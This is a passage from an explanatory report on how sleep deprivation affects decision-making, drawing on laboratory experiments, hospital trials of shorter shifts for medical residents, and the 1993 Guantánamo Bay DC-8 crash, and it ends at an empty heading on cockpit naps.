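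Researchers can also disagree about what counts as risky. In *Altered Postcentral Connectivity after Sleep Deprivation Correlates to Impaired Risk Perception*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023) gave 19 men a game in which each pump of a virtual balloon earned money but might burst it. After 36 hours awake, the men scored lower on "risk perception", measured by how close they came to the bursting point before they stopped and took the money. This score rises and falls almost exactly with the standard measure of risk-taking in the game, so the drop suggests that the men stopped sooner, which a reader could fairly describe as becoming more careful.

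### After a week of short nights

All these experiments kept people awake for at least one whole night. In 2017, Angelina Maric, Christian Baumann and colleagues in Zurich compared such total sleep loss with the more common chronic sleep restriction. Their participants had five hours in bed on each of seven nights, a schedule that *Local slow wave activity over the right prefrontal cortex* (Studler, 2022) also describes. They took more risks after the week of short nights, without noticing the change in themselves, but not after a single sleepless night.

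The University of Zurich's *Lack of sleep increases risk seeking* suggests that a person can become more reckless without any night of severe sleep loss, which makes it one of the most relevant findings for a long crisis. Risk-taking was higher in people whose sleep was shallower over the right side of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The paper presents this link as proven, but it is a correlation. Its result for a sleepless night is also hard to reconcile with Venkatraman's.

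Lim, Bennett and Drummond (2025), in *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating*, asked whether short nights also weaken people's response to feedback. They recruited 36 adults, of whom 34 completed one week with five hours in bed each night and another with nine. At the end of each week, participants made 150 choices between two virtual islands. One island paid a reward on 70 percent of visits and the other on 30 percent, with about a 10 percent chance on each trial that these odds would swap. Participants knew the odds could swap but did not know when they had.

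To describe how people learned, the researchers fitted several models to the choices. In the one that fitted best, each island has a value between 0 and 1, which changes after a visit:

New value = old value + η × (outcome − old value)

The outcome is 1 for a reward and 0 for none. The learning rate, η, is the share of the surprise that a person uses to update an island's value, and it can differ for good and bad outcomes. For rested people it was 0.86 after rewards and 0.84 after failures. At these rates, an island's value of 0.5 rises to 0.93 after a reward, then falls to 0.15 if the next visit fails.

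After the week of short sleep, the learning rate for rewards rose close to 1, so a single success was almost enough to convince people completely. The rate for failures did not reliably change. People also chose slightly more at random, but there was no measurable drop in how often they picked the better island compared with when they were rested.

The amount of sleep lost is only one possible reason these results differ so much from those of the 2015 experiment. Another is that Lim's participants knew the better island could change, while Whitney's had no warning of a change. People in a crisis who expect their assumptions to go out of date may be better protected than those who think the rules are settled.

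Some evidence suggests that short sleep weakens learning from bad outcomes in particular. Gerhardsson, Porada and colleagues (2020), in *Does insufficient sleep affect how you learn from reward or punishment?*, tested 32 adults after two nights of four hours' sleep, and Lim and colleagues describe the result as a selective loss of sensitivity to negative outcomes. In earlier experiments, Lim's group found that sleep-restricted people relied less on new evidence and more on the odds they had started with. By contrast, *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback* reports that two short nights did not change people's willingness to gamble or how much the wording of a choice swayed them. Those participants did not see the results of their gambles, so the experiment does not rule out harm to learning.

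### Caffeine and modafinil

If sleep loss harms flexibility separately from attention, coffee might restore attention but not flexibility, so a person would feel alert but keep making poor decisions. Venkatraman raised this worry in a Duke Health statement, saying that measures to improve alertness "may be inadequate" against the shift toward gains. His experiment did not test any such measure.

*Task Dependency of Sleep Loss-Induced Neurobehavioral Functioning Impairments* (Muck, 2025), a doctoral dissertation from Washington State University, reports an experiment in which participants stayed awake for 38 hours. Between the 17th and 29th hours, they took repeated doses of caffeine, modafinil (a drug that promotes wakefulness) or a placebo. Among people who were vulnerable to sleep loss, caffeine and modafinil were equally good at reducing sleepiness and improving attention, mental speed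 and performance on a reversal task, which tests the flexibility that earlier work had found most at risk.

In people who resisted sleep loss well, neither drug improved attention or reduced sleepiness, but caffeine improved flexibility and modafinil improved mental speed. Modafinil did more for cognitive stability, the ability to hold on to a rule that still works, in vulnerable people, and caffeine did more for it in resilient people. Genes that affected how well the drugs worked on flexibility did not affect how well they worked on attention, and vice versa, which is further evidence that sleep loss impairs the two abilities separately.

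There is therefore less reason to worry about alert people with poor judgment, at least after a single night of lost sleep. The worry could still hold for choices about gains and losses, which Muck did not test. Results after 38 hours awake also don't show what happens to someone who has lived on short sleep and coffee for two months. In a more recent experiment, about 40 adolescents received caffeine or a placebo after either short or long nights. *Limited change in adolescent value-based risk choices following acute sleep restriction* reports that neither sleep nor caffeine changed their risk choices much, so the short nights did little harm that caffeine could have reversed.

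### How reliable the findings are

*Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) is the broadest recent survey of these experiments. It covers 25 articles published from 2014 onward, with 2,276 participants in total. Sleep loss was associated with worse decisions in 16 of the articles and had no significant effect in six. Three of those six dealt with economic choices, such as whether to wait for a larger reward. In another, people who lost only one hour of sleep a night did as well at gambling as rested people.

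The count of 16 out of 25 articles does not combine effect sizes, so a weak result in a small group weighs as much as a strong one in a large group. It also leaves out dissertations and theses, where null results are more likely to be reported. A similar count in *The effects of sleep deprivation on cognitive flexibility* is more mixed. Of 17 studies, eight found harm to flexibility and six found no decline, while two found some improvement.

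Publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, probably inflates the first count but is unlikely to explain all of it. At the usual 5 percent threshold, it would take about 320 studies of a nonexistent effect to produce 16 false positives, though the selective reporting that Guzey complained of could produce as many from far fewer studies. Even so, a real effect of uncertain size seems more plausible than none. The evidence is stronger that sleep loss impairs adapting to a changed rule than that it affects risk-taking, because the Washington team found the same problem in several experiments, while results on risk differ in direction as well as size.

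Some of that disagreement may come from differences between people. Ferrara, Bottasso and colleagues (2015) studied 16 men and 16 women, all students, in *Gender Differences in Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risk and Inequality Aversion*. After a sleepless night, the men took more risks than when rested and the women took fewer, so an average over both sexes would have shown little change. But the sample was small, and splitting it into smaller groups raises the risk of finding patterns that are due to chance.

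The low stakes are another reason for doubt, since Whitney's participants played for pretend money and nobody in any of these experiments stood to lose a patient or a company. Libedinsky, Massar and colleagues (2013), in *Sleep Deprivation Effects on Monetary Rewards*, ran three experiments with 77 young adults in total and found that sleep loss made people less willing to work for money, though no less willing to wait for it. Some bad decisions in the laboratory may therefore reflect a reasonable unwillingness to make an effort for a few dollars, and people in a real crisis would try harder. However, the players in the business game also tried hard, and they still failed.

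The typical volunteer is also a healthy student in their early twenties, working alone on an unfamiliar task. Crisis managers have years of experience, which might help them recognize trouble or might give them stronger habits to overcome. They usually have more than a second to decide, and they have colleagues who can tell them when the situation has changed. In Whitney's 2017 experiment, the researchers announced the new rule, and sleep-deprived volunteers followed it most of the time.

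## Hospital trials of shorter shifts for doctors

Hospital studies include some conditions that the laboratory experiments lack. Doctors have years of training, their mistakes can kill, and nurses and senior colleagues can catch some of those mistakes. Many doctors also routinely work through the night. In the United States, medical graduates train in hospitals for several years as residents (called interns in the first year) and have traditionally worked shifts of 24 hours or more every third or fourth night.

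In 1971, Friedman and colleagues reported that interns made almost twice as many errors reading electrocardiograms after an extended shift as after a night's sleep. But a reading test cannot show whether patients would be better off if the intern went home. Whoever took over might know less about the patients or already have too many of their own. Several trials have tested whether the benefit of rest outweighs these risks, and their results conflict.

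### The 2004 trial in Boston

In *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors*, Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004) compared two schedules in two intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. On the traditional schedule, three interns shared the work, and every third day each worked an extended shift from seven in the morning until noon the next day. On the new schedule, four interns shared the work, and two of them split the long shift. One worked from seven in the morning until ten at night, and the other from nine at night until one the next afternoon. Each intern worked both schedules, one in each unit, and the researchers chose the pairing at random.

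To count errors, six doctors followed the interns day and night for a total of 5,888 hours. Two nurses also read the patients' charts, staff reported incidents, and a computer system flagged suspicious events. Two more doctors, who did not know which schedule the intern had been on, then independently judged each suspected error. An error counted as serious if it harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so.

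In one case, an intern calculated that over 24 hours a patient with heart failure had taken in only 20 milliliters more fluid than he had lost. A nurse thought the patient looked overloaded with fluid and asked for another check. A senior resident recalculated and found the true figure was 2,000 milliliters. The patient promptly got a drug to remove the fluid.

The table gives the interns' serious errors per 1,000 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day).

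| Type of error | Extended shifts | Shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|
| All serious errors | 136.0 | 100.1 |
| Medication | 99.7 | 82.5 |
| Diagnosis | 18.6 | 3.3 |
| Procedures | 8.5 | 6.6 |

Interns made 36 percent more serious errors on the schedule with extended shifts, and 5.6 times as many diagnostic errors. Diagnostic errors include mistakes in taking a patient's history, examining the patient, and ordering or reading a test, so they are closer to errors of judgment than dosing errors are.

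However, the diagnostic result is based on only 24 errors by interns on the traditional schedule and three on the new one. Other staff made four diagnostic errors during the traditional schedule and seven during the new one. For the units as a whole, the rate of diagnostic errors was about twice as high on the traditional schedule, which is still a large difference but much smaller than the 5.6 times found for interns.

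The observers also knew which schedule each intern was on, and the trial took place in a single hospital. Most importantly, the new schedule combined shorter shifts, fewer weekly hours and the chance to nap before a night shift. The trial shows that the whole package reduced errors, but not how much each part contributed.

### What the interns' sleep looked like

Lockley, Cronin and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of Reducing Interns’ Weekly Work Hours on Sleep and Attentional Failures*, recorded the brain waves and eye movements of the 20 interns in this trial, both at work and at home. When people are fighting sleep, their eyes begin to roll slowly while they are still awake, and the researchers counted these episodes as attentional failures. Between eleven at night and seven in the morning, interns averaged 5.5 failures on the traditional schedule and 2.6 on the new one. Thirteen of the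 20 had fewer failures on the new schedule.

The interns worked 84.9 hours a week on the traditional schedule and 65.4 on the new one. Their sleep rose from 6.6 to 7.4 hours a day, so they used only about 30 percent of the extra free time for sleep.

Laboratory volunteers who slept about 6.6 hours a night for a week showed little harm, but the interns reached that average by combining long sleeps with nights of almost none. On the traditional schedule, they had slept two hours or less in the preceding 24 hours during 19 percent of their time at work, compared with 6 percent on the new schedule. A crisis team that tracked only its average sleep would miss how often its members worked after almost no sleep.

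Lockley and colleagues doubted that cutting weekly hours alone would have worked as well. Fewer extended shifts could have reduced interns' weekly hours by a similar amount, but interns would still have worked through whole nights after a full day. The trial did not test that alternative.

### What interns reported about themselves

In *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures*, Barger, Ayas and colleagues (2006) tested whether the link between extended shifts and errors held outside one Boston hospital. They collected 17,003 monthly reports from 2,737 interns across the country on their shifts, sleep and mistakes. They compared months when an intern worked many extended shifts to months when the same intern worked none, so lasting differences in how careful interns were could not explain the result.

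Interns reported at least one significant error due to fatigue in 3.8 percent of months with no extended shifts, 9.8 percent of months with one to four, and 16 percent of months with five or more. For the same intern, the odds of such an error were 3.5 times as high in months with one to four extended shifts as in months with none, and 7.5 times as high in months with five or more. The odds of reporting a fatigue-related error that ended in a patient's death were 4.1 times as high with five or more extended shifts, but these deaths were rare and the true figure could plausibly be between 1.4 and 12.

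These are self-reports, and the question asked interns to judge whether sleep deprivation or fatigue had caused them to make a significant error. An intern who had just worked seven 30-hour shifts could easily blame tiredness for a mistake that he would have put down to inexperience in an easier month. But if that fully explained the results, errors blamed on other causes should have become rarer in the hard months. Instead, the odds of those errors rose by 40 percent in months with five or more extended shifts.

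Interns might also have had more chances to make mistakes in months with many extended shifts, because they were more often on busy wards. Barger and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation using only months on hospital wards and got almost the same odds. Fewer than one in five interns who received the invitation signed up, and the researchers could not rule out that those with a particular interest in working hours were more likely to volunteer.

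Doctors also notice fewer of their errors than an independent observer does. The survey would understate the harm in the hardest months if tired interns are worse at catching their own mistakes, and overstate it if they are more anxious about having made them. We can't tell from the survey which of these happened.

A car crash is a relatively objective outcome. *When Policy Meets Physiology*, by Lockley, Landrigan and colleagues, describes a nationwide survey in which residents were 2.3 times as likely to crash after a shift of 24 hours or more as after a shorter one. Each extended shift in a month raised that month's risk of a crash by 16.2 percent. This is good evidence that extended shifts left residents dangerously tired when they drove home, but it does not show how well they had treated patients earlier in the shift.

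### Trials that counted deaths

In 2011, the council that accredits American residency programs banned shifts of more than 16 hours for first-year residents. It reversed the ban six years later, largely because of a trial called FIRST. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) describes FIRST as a randomized trial in surgical training programs, in which limiting first-year residents' shifts made no difference to the rate of death or serious surgical complications. A later trial, iCOMPARE, randomly assigned internal medicine training programs to allow or prohibit extended shifts, and it also found no change in deaths.

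Deaths are a useful measure because nobody has to judge whether one occurred. The doctors who observed interns in Boston had to judge whether an error had been made, and they knew which schedule each intern was working. If extended shifts killed many patients, trials like FIRST and iCOMPARE would have had a good chance of showing it.

Death rates are much less likely to show smaller harms. Of the 176 serious errors that Boston interns made during 385 admissions on the traditional schedule, colleagues caught 91 before they reached the patient, 58 reached the patient without causing detectable harm, and 27 caused an injury. The injury rate was 21 percent lower on the new schedule, though that difference could easily be due to chance. If it was real, the new schedule would have prevented about six of the 27 injuries, and probably few of those would have been fatal. Meanwhile, 49 patients died,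 many of them presumably because they were already critically ill.

Death rates may not reflect even a large drop in serious errors. In the Boston trial, interns made far fewer serious errors on the new schedule, but 14.5 percent of admissions ended in death, compared with 12.7 percent on the traditional one. The difference was not statistically significant, and there is no reason to think that the shorter shifts caused it.

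A count of deaths therefore measures how well the whole hospital prevents harm, including the nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors who catch an intern's mistakes. It is a weaker measure of how many mistakes a tired person makes. Where fewer colleagues check the work, the same number of mistakes could do more damage.

In FIRST and iCOMPARE, hospitals also decided for themselves how to replace the extended shifts, and FIRST did not record how many patients each resident looked after. A hospital that hired more doctors and one that gave its existing doctors more patients would have counted as the same intervention. Landrigan and colleagues add that iCOMPARE was too small to settle the question, although they were hardly neutral, having already published evidence for shorter shifts.

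### More errors on shorter shifts

Landrigan's group then ran a larger trial, called ROSTERS, in six pediatric intensive care units across the United States between 2013 and 2017. Each unit used extended shifts for one year and a schedule without them for another, in random order. The researchers ignored the first four months of each year to let the staff settle in, then collected data for eight. This let them compare each unit with itself over the same months of the year.

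On the shorter schedule, residents typically worked a night shift, had about 24 hours off, and then worked two or three day shifts, none of them longer than 16 hours. All were in at least their second year of training. Observers followed them for 72,102 hours, about 12 times as long as in the Boston trial.

The researchers expected the shorter schedule to reduce errors, but residents made 23 percent more serious errors without extended shifts (97.1 per 1,000 patient-days) than with them (79.0). After the researchers adjusted for differences between the units and between the two periods, the increase was 53 percent (relative risk 1.53). The observers knew which schedule was in force, as they had in Boston, but the researchers had hoped for fewer errors on the shorter one, so bias toward the result they wanted is an unlikely explanation.

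Results varied widely among the six units. In three, residents made more serious errors on the shorter schedule, with relative risks of 1.51, 2.38 and 5.90. Two showed no clear difference. In the sixth, the relative risk was 0.24, so residents made less than a quarter as many serious errors on the shorter schedule as on the one with extended shifts. A schedule is unlikely to affect the human body so differently from one city to another, so something about the units themselves must have mattered a great deal.

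Tiredness is a poor explanation for the extra errors, because the residents on shorter shifts worked less and slept more. They worked 61.9 hours a week instead of 68.4, and they got less than four hours of sleep in 9 percent of 24-hour periods, compared with 25 percent on the schedule with extended shifts.

But under the new schedule, the average number of patients per resident also rose by 31 percent, from 6.7 to 8.8. Landrigan and colleagues cite evidence that safety in intensive care may suffer when a doctor looks after more than seven patients a day.

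The Boston trial had avoided this by adding a fourth intern. Three interns working 84.9 hours a week provide about 255 hours, and four working 65.4 provide about 262, so the unit lost no cover. In ROSTERS, each unit decided how to staff the new schedule. Shorter hours alone would have given each resident about 10 percent more patients. The units also had 7 percent more patient-days during the shorter schedule, which brings the expected increase to roughly 18 percent. The rest of the 31 percent increase probably came from how the units rearranged their staff.

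Errors by other staff also rose. Serious errors across the ROSTERS units increased from 131.5 per 1,000 patient-days with extended shifts to 181.3 without them. Excluding the residents' own errors, the rate rose 60 percent, from 52.5 to 84.2, although the trial had not set out to change other staff's shifts. In Boston, errors that did not involve interns had stayed about the same. With fewer residents present in the ROSTERS units, nurses and senior doctors may have had more work, or there may have been fewer people to notice a slip.

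### Was it the schedule or the workload?

Landrigan's team tried to estimate the effect the shorter schedule would have had if the workload had stayed the same. They used a model to estimate how errors rise with the number of patients per resident, subtracted that part of the increase, and attributed the rest to the schedule. The result changed greatly depending on how they entered workload into the model.

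| How the model treats workload | Relative risk on the shorter schedule |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1.53 |
| As a smooth curve | 0.54 |
| In four groups, from low to high | 0.74 |
| In three groups, from low to high | 1.32 |

The shorter schedule appears to cut serious errors by almost half when the analysis uses a smooth curve, but to increase errors by a third when it uses three groups. The 95 percent confidence interval for the smooth-curve result, 0.35 to 0.85, seems to rule out chance.

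The estimate is unstable partly because the researchers had only 12 workload figures, an average for each of the six units on each of the two schedules. Workload generally rose when the shorter schedule came in, so the effects of the two changes were hard to separate. The result therefore depends on the assumed shape of the relationship between workload and errors. The confidence interval was calculated as if that shape were known, which makes the estimate look far more certain than it is.

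Dividing the unadjusted risk by the adjusted one shows roughly how much each version assumes the extra patients raised the number of serious errors. For the smooth curve, 1.53 divided by 0.54 is 2.8, so the extra patients would have to nearly triple serious errors, which is a large effect for a 31 percent increase in workload. For the version with three groups, the ratio is only 1.16. Broad groups can instead understate the effect of workload, because a unit could take on many more patients per resident and still stay in the same group, and the model would then attribute the extra errors to the schedule.

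The effect of the schedule also seemed to depend on how busy a unit already was. Only the three units with the most patients per resident at the outset got worse, and only the unit with the fewest improved. If that pattern is real, no single number describes the effect of shorter shifts. But the researchers looked for the pattern after seeing the results, and there were only six units. They call the workload findings exploratory and warn that differences in supervision or handoffs could also have played a part.

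A more basic reason not to treat 0.54 as the trial's true result is that the new schedule itself raised the workload, so the increase was part of what the hospitals did. The unadjusted figure shows what happened when six units abolished extended shifts with the staff they had, while the adjusted figures are guesses about what would have happened with enough extra staff. A manager who sends exhausted people home and leaves their work to those who remain should expect something closer to the unadjusted result.

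### Better attention, but more errors

*Extended Work Shifts and Neurobehavioral Performance in Resident-Physicians*, a companion study by Rahman, Sullivan and colleagues, measured the attention of 294 of the residents in ROSTERS. About once a week, the residents took the PVT two to five times during a shift. They averaged 6.8 lapses per test on the schedule with extended shifts and 2.9 on the one with shorter shifts. The difference was clearest between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m.

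Residents' attention also got worse during their stints of about four weeks in intensive care, with more lapses in the third and fourth weeks on both schedules. With extended shifts, they did worse at the start of a shift in the fourth week than at the end of a shift in the first. The decline was much milder on the shorter schedule, but it occurred even though those residents slept at least seven hours a day on average. This is some of the best evidence that fatigue builds up over weeks of real work. The study can't separate the effect of sleep loss from that of working in intensive care for four weeks, and it stopped after a month.

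Each additional lapse was associated with an increase of only about 1 percent in residents' rate of serious errors. The shorter schedule reduced lapses by 3.9 per test, which would predict about 4 percent fewer serious errors. An increase in workload could easily cancel out a benefit of that size.

The true link may be stronger, because a resident took only 11 to 14 tests in a typical month, and so rough a measure of attention tends to understate any relationship. Still, the result is a reason not to use the PVT as a stand-in for safe work, since the residents' scores improved greatly while their units became more dangerous.

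Rahman and colleagues also adjusted for workload and found that the shorter schedule roughly halved the error rate among these residents (relative risk 0.48). They concluded that the decision to bring back extended shifts for first-year residents had been premature. But their adjustment uses much the same workload figures from the same six units as the main trial's, so it has the same weakness and isn't independent confirmation. The improvement in attention is much better supported, and it agrees with the eye recordings from Boston.

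### What gets lost in a handoff

If a hospital shortens shifts without hiring anyone, it has to give each doctor more patients or pass patients between doctors more often. Each handover risks losing information. A doctor who has watched a patient all day knows which treatments have failed and which test result looked odd, but can pass on only part of that in a few minutes of conversation. The doctor has to guess which part will matter overnight, and the colleague who takes over may not know what to ask.

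The Boston researchers planned for this by giving the outgoing and incoming interns an hour of overlap each evening and designing a computerized handoff form, though the interns never fully adopted it. Some teams handed over properly every evening, but in others the night intern often did not know important details about patients the day intern had admitted, and sometimes described them badly on the morning round. Many staff came to see communication as a problem. Interns still made fewer serious errors under the new schedule, so in that trial its benefits outweighed any harm from poor handoffs.

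Evidence from earlier reforms is mixed. When New York State cut residents' hours, doctors more often had to cover for patients they did not know, and a study found that medical complications increased. In another hospital, residents worked fewer hours but covered less often for unfamiliar patients, and their errors fell. Both studies only compared outcomes before and after the change, so other developments could explain either result. Together they suggest that patients may be safer when the person who takes over already knows the case.

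In ROSTERS, the number of patients handed off each evening rose in all six units. Only three units became less safe, and one became much safer, so more frequent handoffs cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers found no obvious sign that units with better handoff procedures had done better, but they did not directly measure how much information was lost.

Hospitals can also improve the handoff itself. In the I-PASS program, the outgoing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarizes the case, lists what still needs doing and explains what might go wrong. The incoming doctor repeats the main points back. Starmer and colleagues reported in 2014 that medical errors fell by about a quarter after nine hospitals introduced the program. Their study was also a before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that hospitals can avoid some of the drawbacks of shorter shifts.

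A handoff can also help, because it brings in someone who has no stake in the earlier decisions. In the case of the miscalculated fluid, the intern had reported that the patient was stable, but a nurse and a senior resident found the mistake. None of these trials measured how often someone new to a case catches an error that the tired person would have missed.

### Weekly hours and errors

The trials changed the length of shifts and of the working week together. Surveys give more information about weekly hours alone, but they are weaker evidence of cause and effect. *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession* (Scott-Marshall, 2024) reviewed 52 studies from many industries for a federation of Canadian nurses' unions. In one of them, a survey of 11,516 American nurses, those who worked more than 40 hours a week had a 28 percent higher risk of medication errors. In another, with 2,813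 American residents, working more than 80 hours a week was associated with more medical errors and more conflict with colleagues.

The review also describes a survey of 301 anesthetists in New Zealand. Half of the trainees and 27 percent of the specialists worked more hours a week than they considered safe, and those who did were more likely to report errors. Some doctors may have lowered their idea of a safe limit because they had recently made a mistake, which could explain part of the link.

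Some figures in this literature are predictions of errors rather than counts. In a study that tracked the sleep of 27 residents with wrist monitors, the researchers predicted from the residents' fatigue that the risk of medical errors would be 22 percent higher. The results from ROSTERS show that such predictions can be far from what happens on a ward.

In *Association of sleep quality with duty hours, mental health, and medical errors*, Nagasaki, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) analyzed survey answers from 5,095 residents in Japan who were in their first two years of training. About half slept six hours a night, and nearly a quarter worked 80 hours a week or more. Over the previous year, 18.7 percent had made at least one error that they classed as severe. Residents with symptoms of insomnia reported more errors, but those who slept less did not, once the researchers had allowed for working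 hours, workload, depression and other differences.

This is evidence against a simple link between short sleep and mistakes, though it is weaker than the size of the survey suggests. The residents reported their sleep for the past month but their errors for the past year, and many would have changed departments during that year. They also gave their average sleep in whole hours, which would hide the sleepless nights that stood out in Boston. Insomnia might cause errors, but a resident who has harmed a patient may also lie awake because of it.

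## The 1993 Guantánamo Bay crash and the limits on pilots' hours

Airline crews usually start and finish work together, so the people who should notice a pilot's error are often as tired as he is, whereas the nurse who catches an exhausted intern's mistake may have started her shift only an hour earlier. On August 18, 1993, American International Airways flight 808, a Douglas DC-8 cargo jet with three tired men in the cockpit, crashed a quarter of a mile short of the runway at the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. The impact and a fire destroyed the plane, but all three men survived with serious injuries.

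The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes in the United States, named the effects of fatigue on the crew's judgment, decision-making and flying among the probable causes of the crash. Rosekind (2011), a sleep scientist and by then a board member, describes it as the first aviation accident in which the NTSB cited fatigue as a probable cause.

### Two nights of flying

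The captain and first officer reported for work in Atlanta at 11 p.m. on August 16 and flew until late the next morning. The flight engineer joined them partway. All three went off duty in Dallas at noon for 11 hours, so they had to sleep during the day. They reported again at 11 p.m., flew through a second night and landed in Atlanta just before 8 a.m., expecting to be free until that evening.

The captain was on his way home when he telephoned his wife, who told him the company wanted him back at the airport immediately. Another plane had broken down, and his crew had to collect its freight in Norfolk, Virginia, deliver it to Guantánamo and then fly back to Atlanta empty. He later said he had felt tired when he accepted the trip, but not so tired that he considered it unsafe.

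When the plane crashed, the crew had been on duty for about 18 hours. The sleep figures below come from the NTSB's accident report. Albright (2014), a pilot, reproduces much of the report on his website.

| Crew member | Hours awake at the crash | Hours of sleep before that |
|---|---|---|
| Captain | 23.5 | 5 |
| First officer | 19 | 6 |
| Flight engineer | 21 | 6 |

All three had therefore been awake at least as long as the volunteers whose scores on most tests had matched those at a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent. Unlike those volunteers, they had also slept too little beforehand and at the wrong time of day.

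### The harder runway

The first officer asked to land toward the west, on Guantánamo's runway 28. A few minutes later the captain suggested runway 10, the same strip from the other end, "just for the heck of it to see how it is". He said that if they missed, they could come back around and land on 28.

Runway 10 was much harder for a large jet to land on because Cuban airspace began three quarters of a mile from its western end. Airline pilots normally line up with a runway at least two miles out and more than 500 feet above it. On this approach, the captain had to make a tight, low turn inside the boundary and level the wings almost over the start of the runway. The tower asked whether the crew would like runway 28, but the first officer said they would try 10 first.

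As they came in, the first officer advised the captain to leave himself plenty of time to straighten out and warned that he was getting in close before starting his turn. The captain replied that he had it. He was having trouble finding the runway and was also looking for a strobe light that marked the border. The controller had told the crew to use the light, not knowing that it wasn't working. A NASA researcher who studied the cockpit recording counted seven comments about the strobe.

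Meanwhile the plane was slowing down. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994) to the airline, both the first officer and the flight engineer expressed doubt that they would make it. The flight engineer warned repeatedly about the airspeed, but the first officer did not back him up strongly or tell the captain how steeply the plane was banking. The captain did not regain the lost speed or break off the approach.

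He had started the turn too late to reach the runway, so he banked more steeply. In a steady turn, the wings have to hold the plane up and also pull it around the curve. The extra load depends on the angle of bank:

Load factor = 1 / cos(bank angle)

The speed at which the wings stall, or stop producing enough lift, rises with the square root of the load factor. At a bank of 30 degrees, the load factor is 1.15 and the stalling speed is about 7 percent higher than in level flight. At 50 degrees, the load factor is 1.56 and the stalling speed is about 25 percent higher. Flight 808 was banked less than 30 degrees at the start of the turn and more than 50 in its last seven seconds, while it was still slowing down.

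The captain had about five seconds to act after the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off. The NTSB calculated that the plane could not have completed the approach from where it began its turn, but that the crash became inevitable only when he steepened the bank and let the plane stall. Leveling the wings, applying full power and flying around for another try could have saved it.

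The captain's plan included a safe alternative, but the crew had never agreed on when to take it. The NTSB thought that if they had discussed the difficulties beforehand, they would have known when to abandon the landing. The captain had chosen the runway without consulting the others, although he then invited them to speak up if anything made them uncomfortable. They did so mildly, when he was already absorbed in searching for the light.

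### The case for fatigue

The NTSB asked NASA's fatigue researchers to examine the crew's history. In *Analysis of Crew Fatigue in AIA Guantanamo Bay Aviation Accident*, Rosekind, Gregory and colleagues (1994) looked for and found three conditions known to impair people: accumulated sleep loss, long continuous wakefulness, and work at a sleepy time of day. The crash happened just before five in the afternoon, when the body clock makes people sleepier even if they have slept well.

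This showed that the crew were probably impaired, but not that the impairment had caused the crash. To judge whether it had, the researchers compared what the crew did with the known effects of sleep loss. In the cockpit recording they found poor decisions, slow responses and fixation on the strobe. The captain also testified that he had felt "lethargic and indifferent" just before the accident, and this indifference resembles feedback blunting.

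FlightGlobal, a trade publication, argues that fatigue can rarely be proven to have caused an accident. That objection is sound, and NASA itself concluded only that the data supported the fatigue hypothesis. FlightGlobal also claims that the board's verdict on flight 808 rested on the common belief that 18 hours is too long a shift for such a job, which is unfair because the investigators did use scientific evidence.

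The sleep history was an estimate. Rosekind and colleagues used averages and conservative figures to reconcile conflicting accounts. The captain described his own state after the crash, when he had reason to blame tiredness rather than carelessness. Rested people also fixate on one problem and ignore warnings, and an investigator who already knows that a crew was exhausted can easily blame tiredness for an ordinary mistake.

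The runway is another possible explanation. The NTSB thought the pilot of a heavy jet probably could not obey all the airspace restrictions on runway 10 without banking too steeply at low altitude. There had been other recent accidents and incidents at Guantánamo, and in January 1994 the military banned its civilian contractors from using the runway. About five months before the crash, the captain had watched the airline's training video on the airport, but it did not explain why the approach was so difficult. A military representative in Norfolk had a briefing form with a photograph of the runway but did not give it to the captain because he thought the captain had flown to Guantánamo before.

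Hours awake do not neatly explain who noticed the danger, either. The NTSB found that the flight engineer knew more about the plane's position than either pilot did, even though he had been awake two hours longer than the first officer and his airline did not require him to watch the video. He wasn't flying the plane, which may have left him freer to watch the instruments. The difference may also reflect the large variation between people seen in laboratory studies.

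A single crash has no comparison group, so nobody knows how many equally tired crews landed safely that week. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1994) to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, the NTSB cited its study of 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which human performance played a part. The number and types of errors differed with how long the pilots had been awake. The study supports a general link between time awake and mistakes, but it includes only accidents, so it cannot show how much being awake for a long time raises the chance of one.

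Fatigue therefore seems likely to have contributed to the crash of flight 808, though this has not been proven. A rested captain could also have misjudged that turn. Fatigue better explains why three experienced men did not abandon the approach when they had an easier runway available and no urgent need to land on this one.

### Catching errors in a simulator

Renée Petrilli, Matthew Thomas and colleagues in Australia studied the same abilities under controlled conditions by putting two-pilot Boeing 747 crews through a realistic simulated flight. Some crews had just returned from an international trip, and others had been resting at home. The researchers recorded each crew's errors, whether anyone noticed them and how the crew responded, and related these to how much each pilot had slept.

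Crews who had slept less made more errors, but first officers who had slept less were better at detecting errors than those who had slept more. Captains who had slept less were more likely to leave an error unresolved after the crew had noticed it. Less sleep was also associated with choosing lower-risk options.

The results suggest that tired crews can compensate. A first officer who knows that both pilots are short of sleep may check more carefully, and a crew that doubts its alertness has good reason to choose the option with more margin for error. Laboratory volunteers had no colleague to check, which may be one reason some of them took more risks after sleep loss.

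But catching an error helps only if someone corrects it. On flight 808, the rest of the crew noticed that the plane was too close and too slow, but the captain did not act. Captains who were short of sleep showed much the same weakness in the simulator. The flight 808 captain's choice of runway, however, was incautious.

This reassurance is limited. The researchers could not randomly assign how much each pilot slept, so other differences between the crews may explain part of the pattern. People also tend to be careful when they know that experts are watching them in a simulator. And people must recognize that they are tired before they can compensate for it, but participants in the 14-night laboratory experiment did this less and less reliably as their attention declined.

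The NTSB hoped that training could help crews compensate for fatigue more reliably. Airlines teach crew resource management, which trains crews to share information, question decisions and speak up early. Both pilots of flight 808 had taken a two-day class at another airline, but their own company had only an informal program. The board thought that thorough practice might have offset the effects of fatigue enough for the crew to avoid the danger or recover from it. This is plausible, but the investigation did not test it on tired crews.

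### Naps in the cockpit

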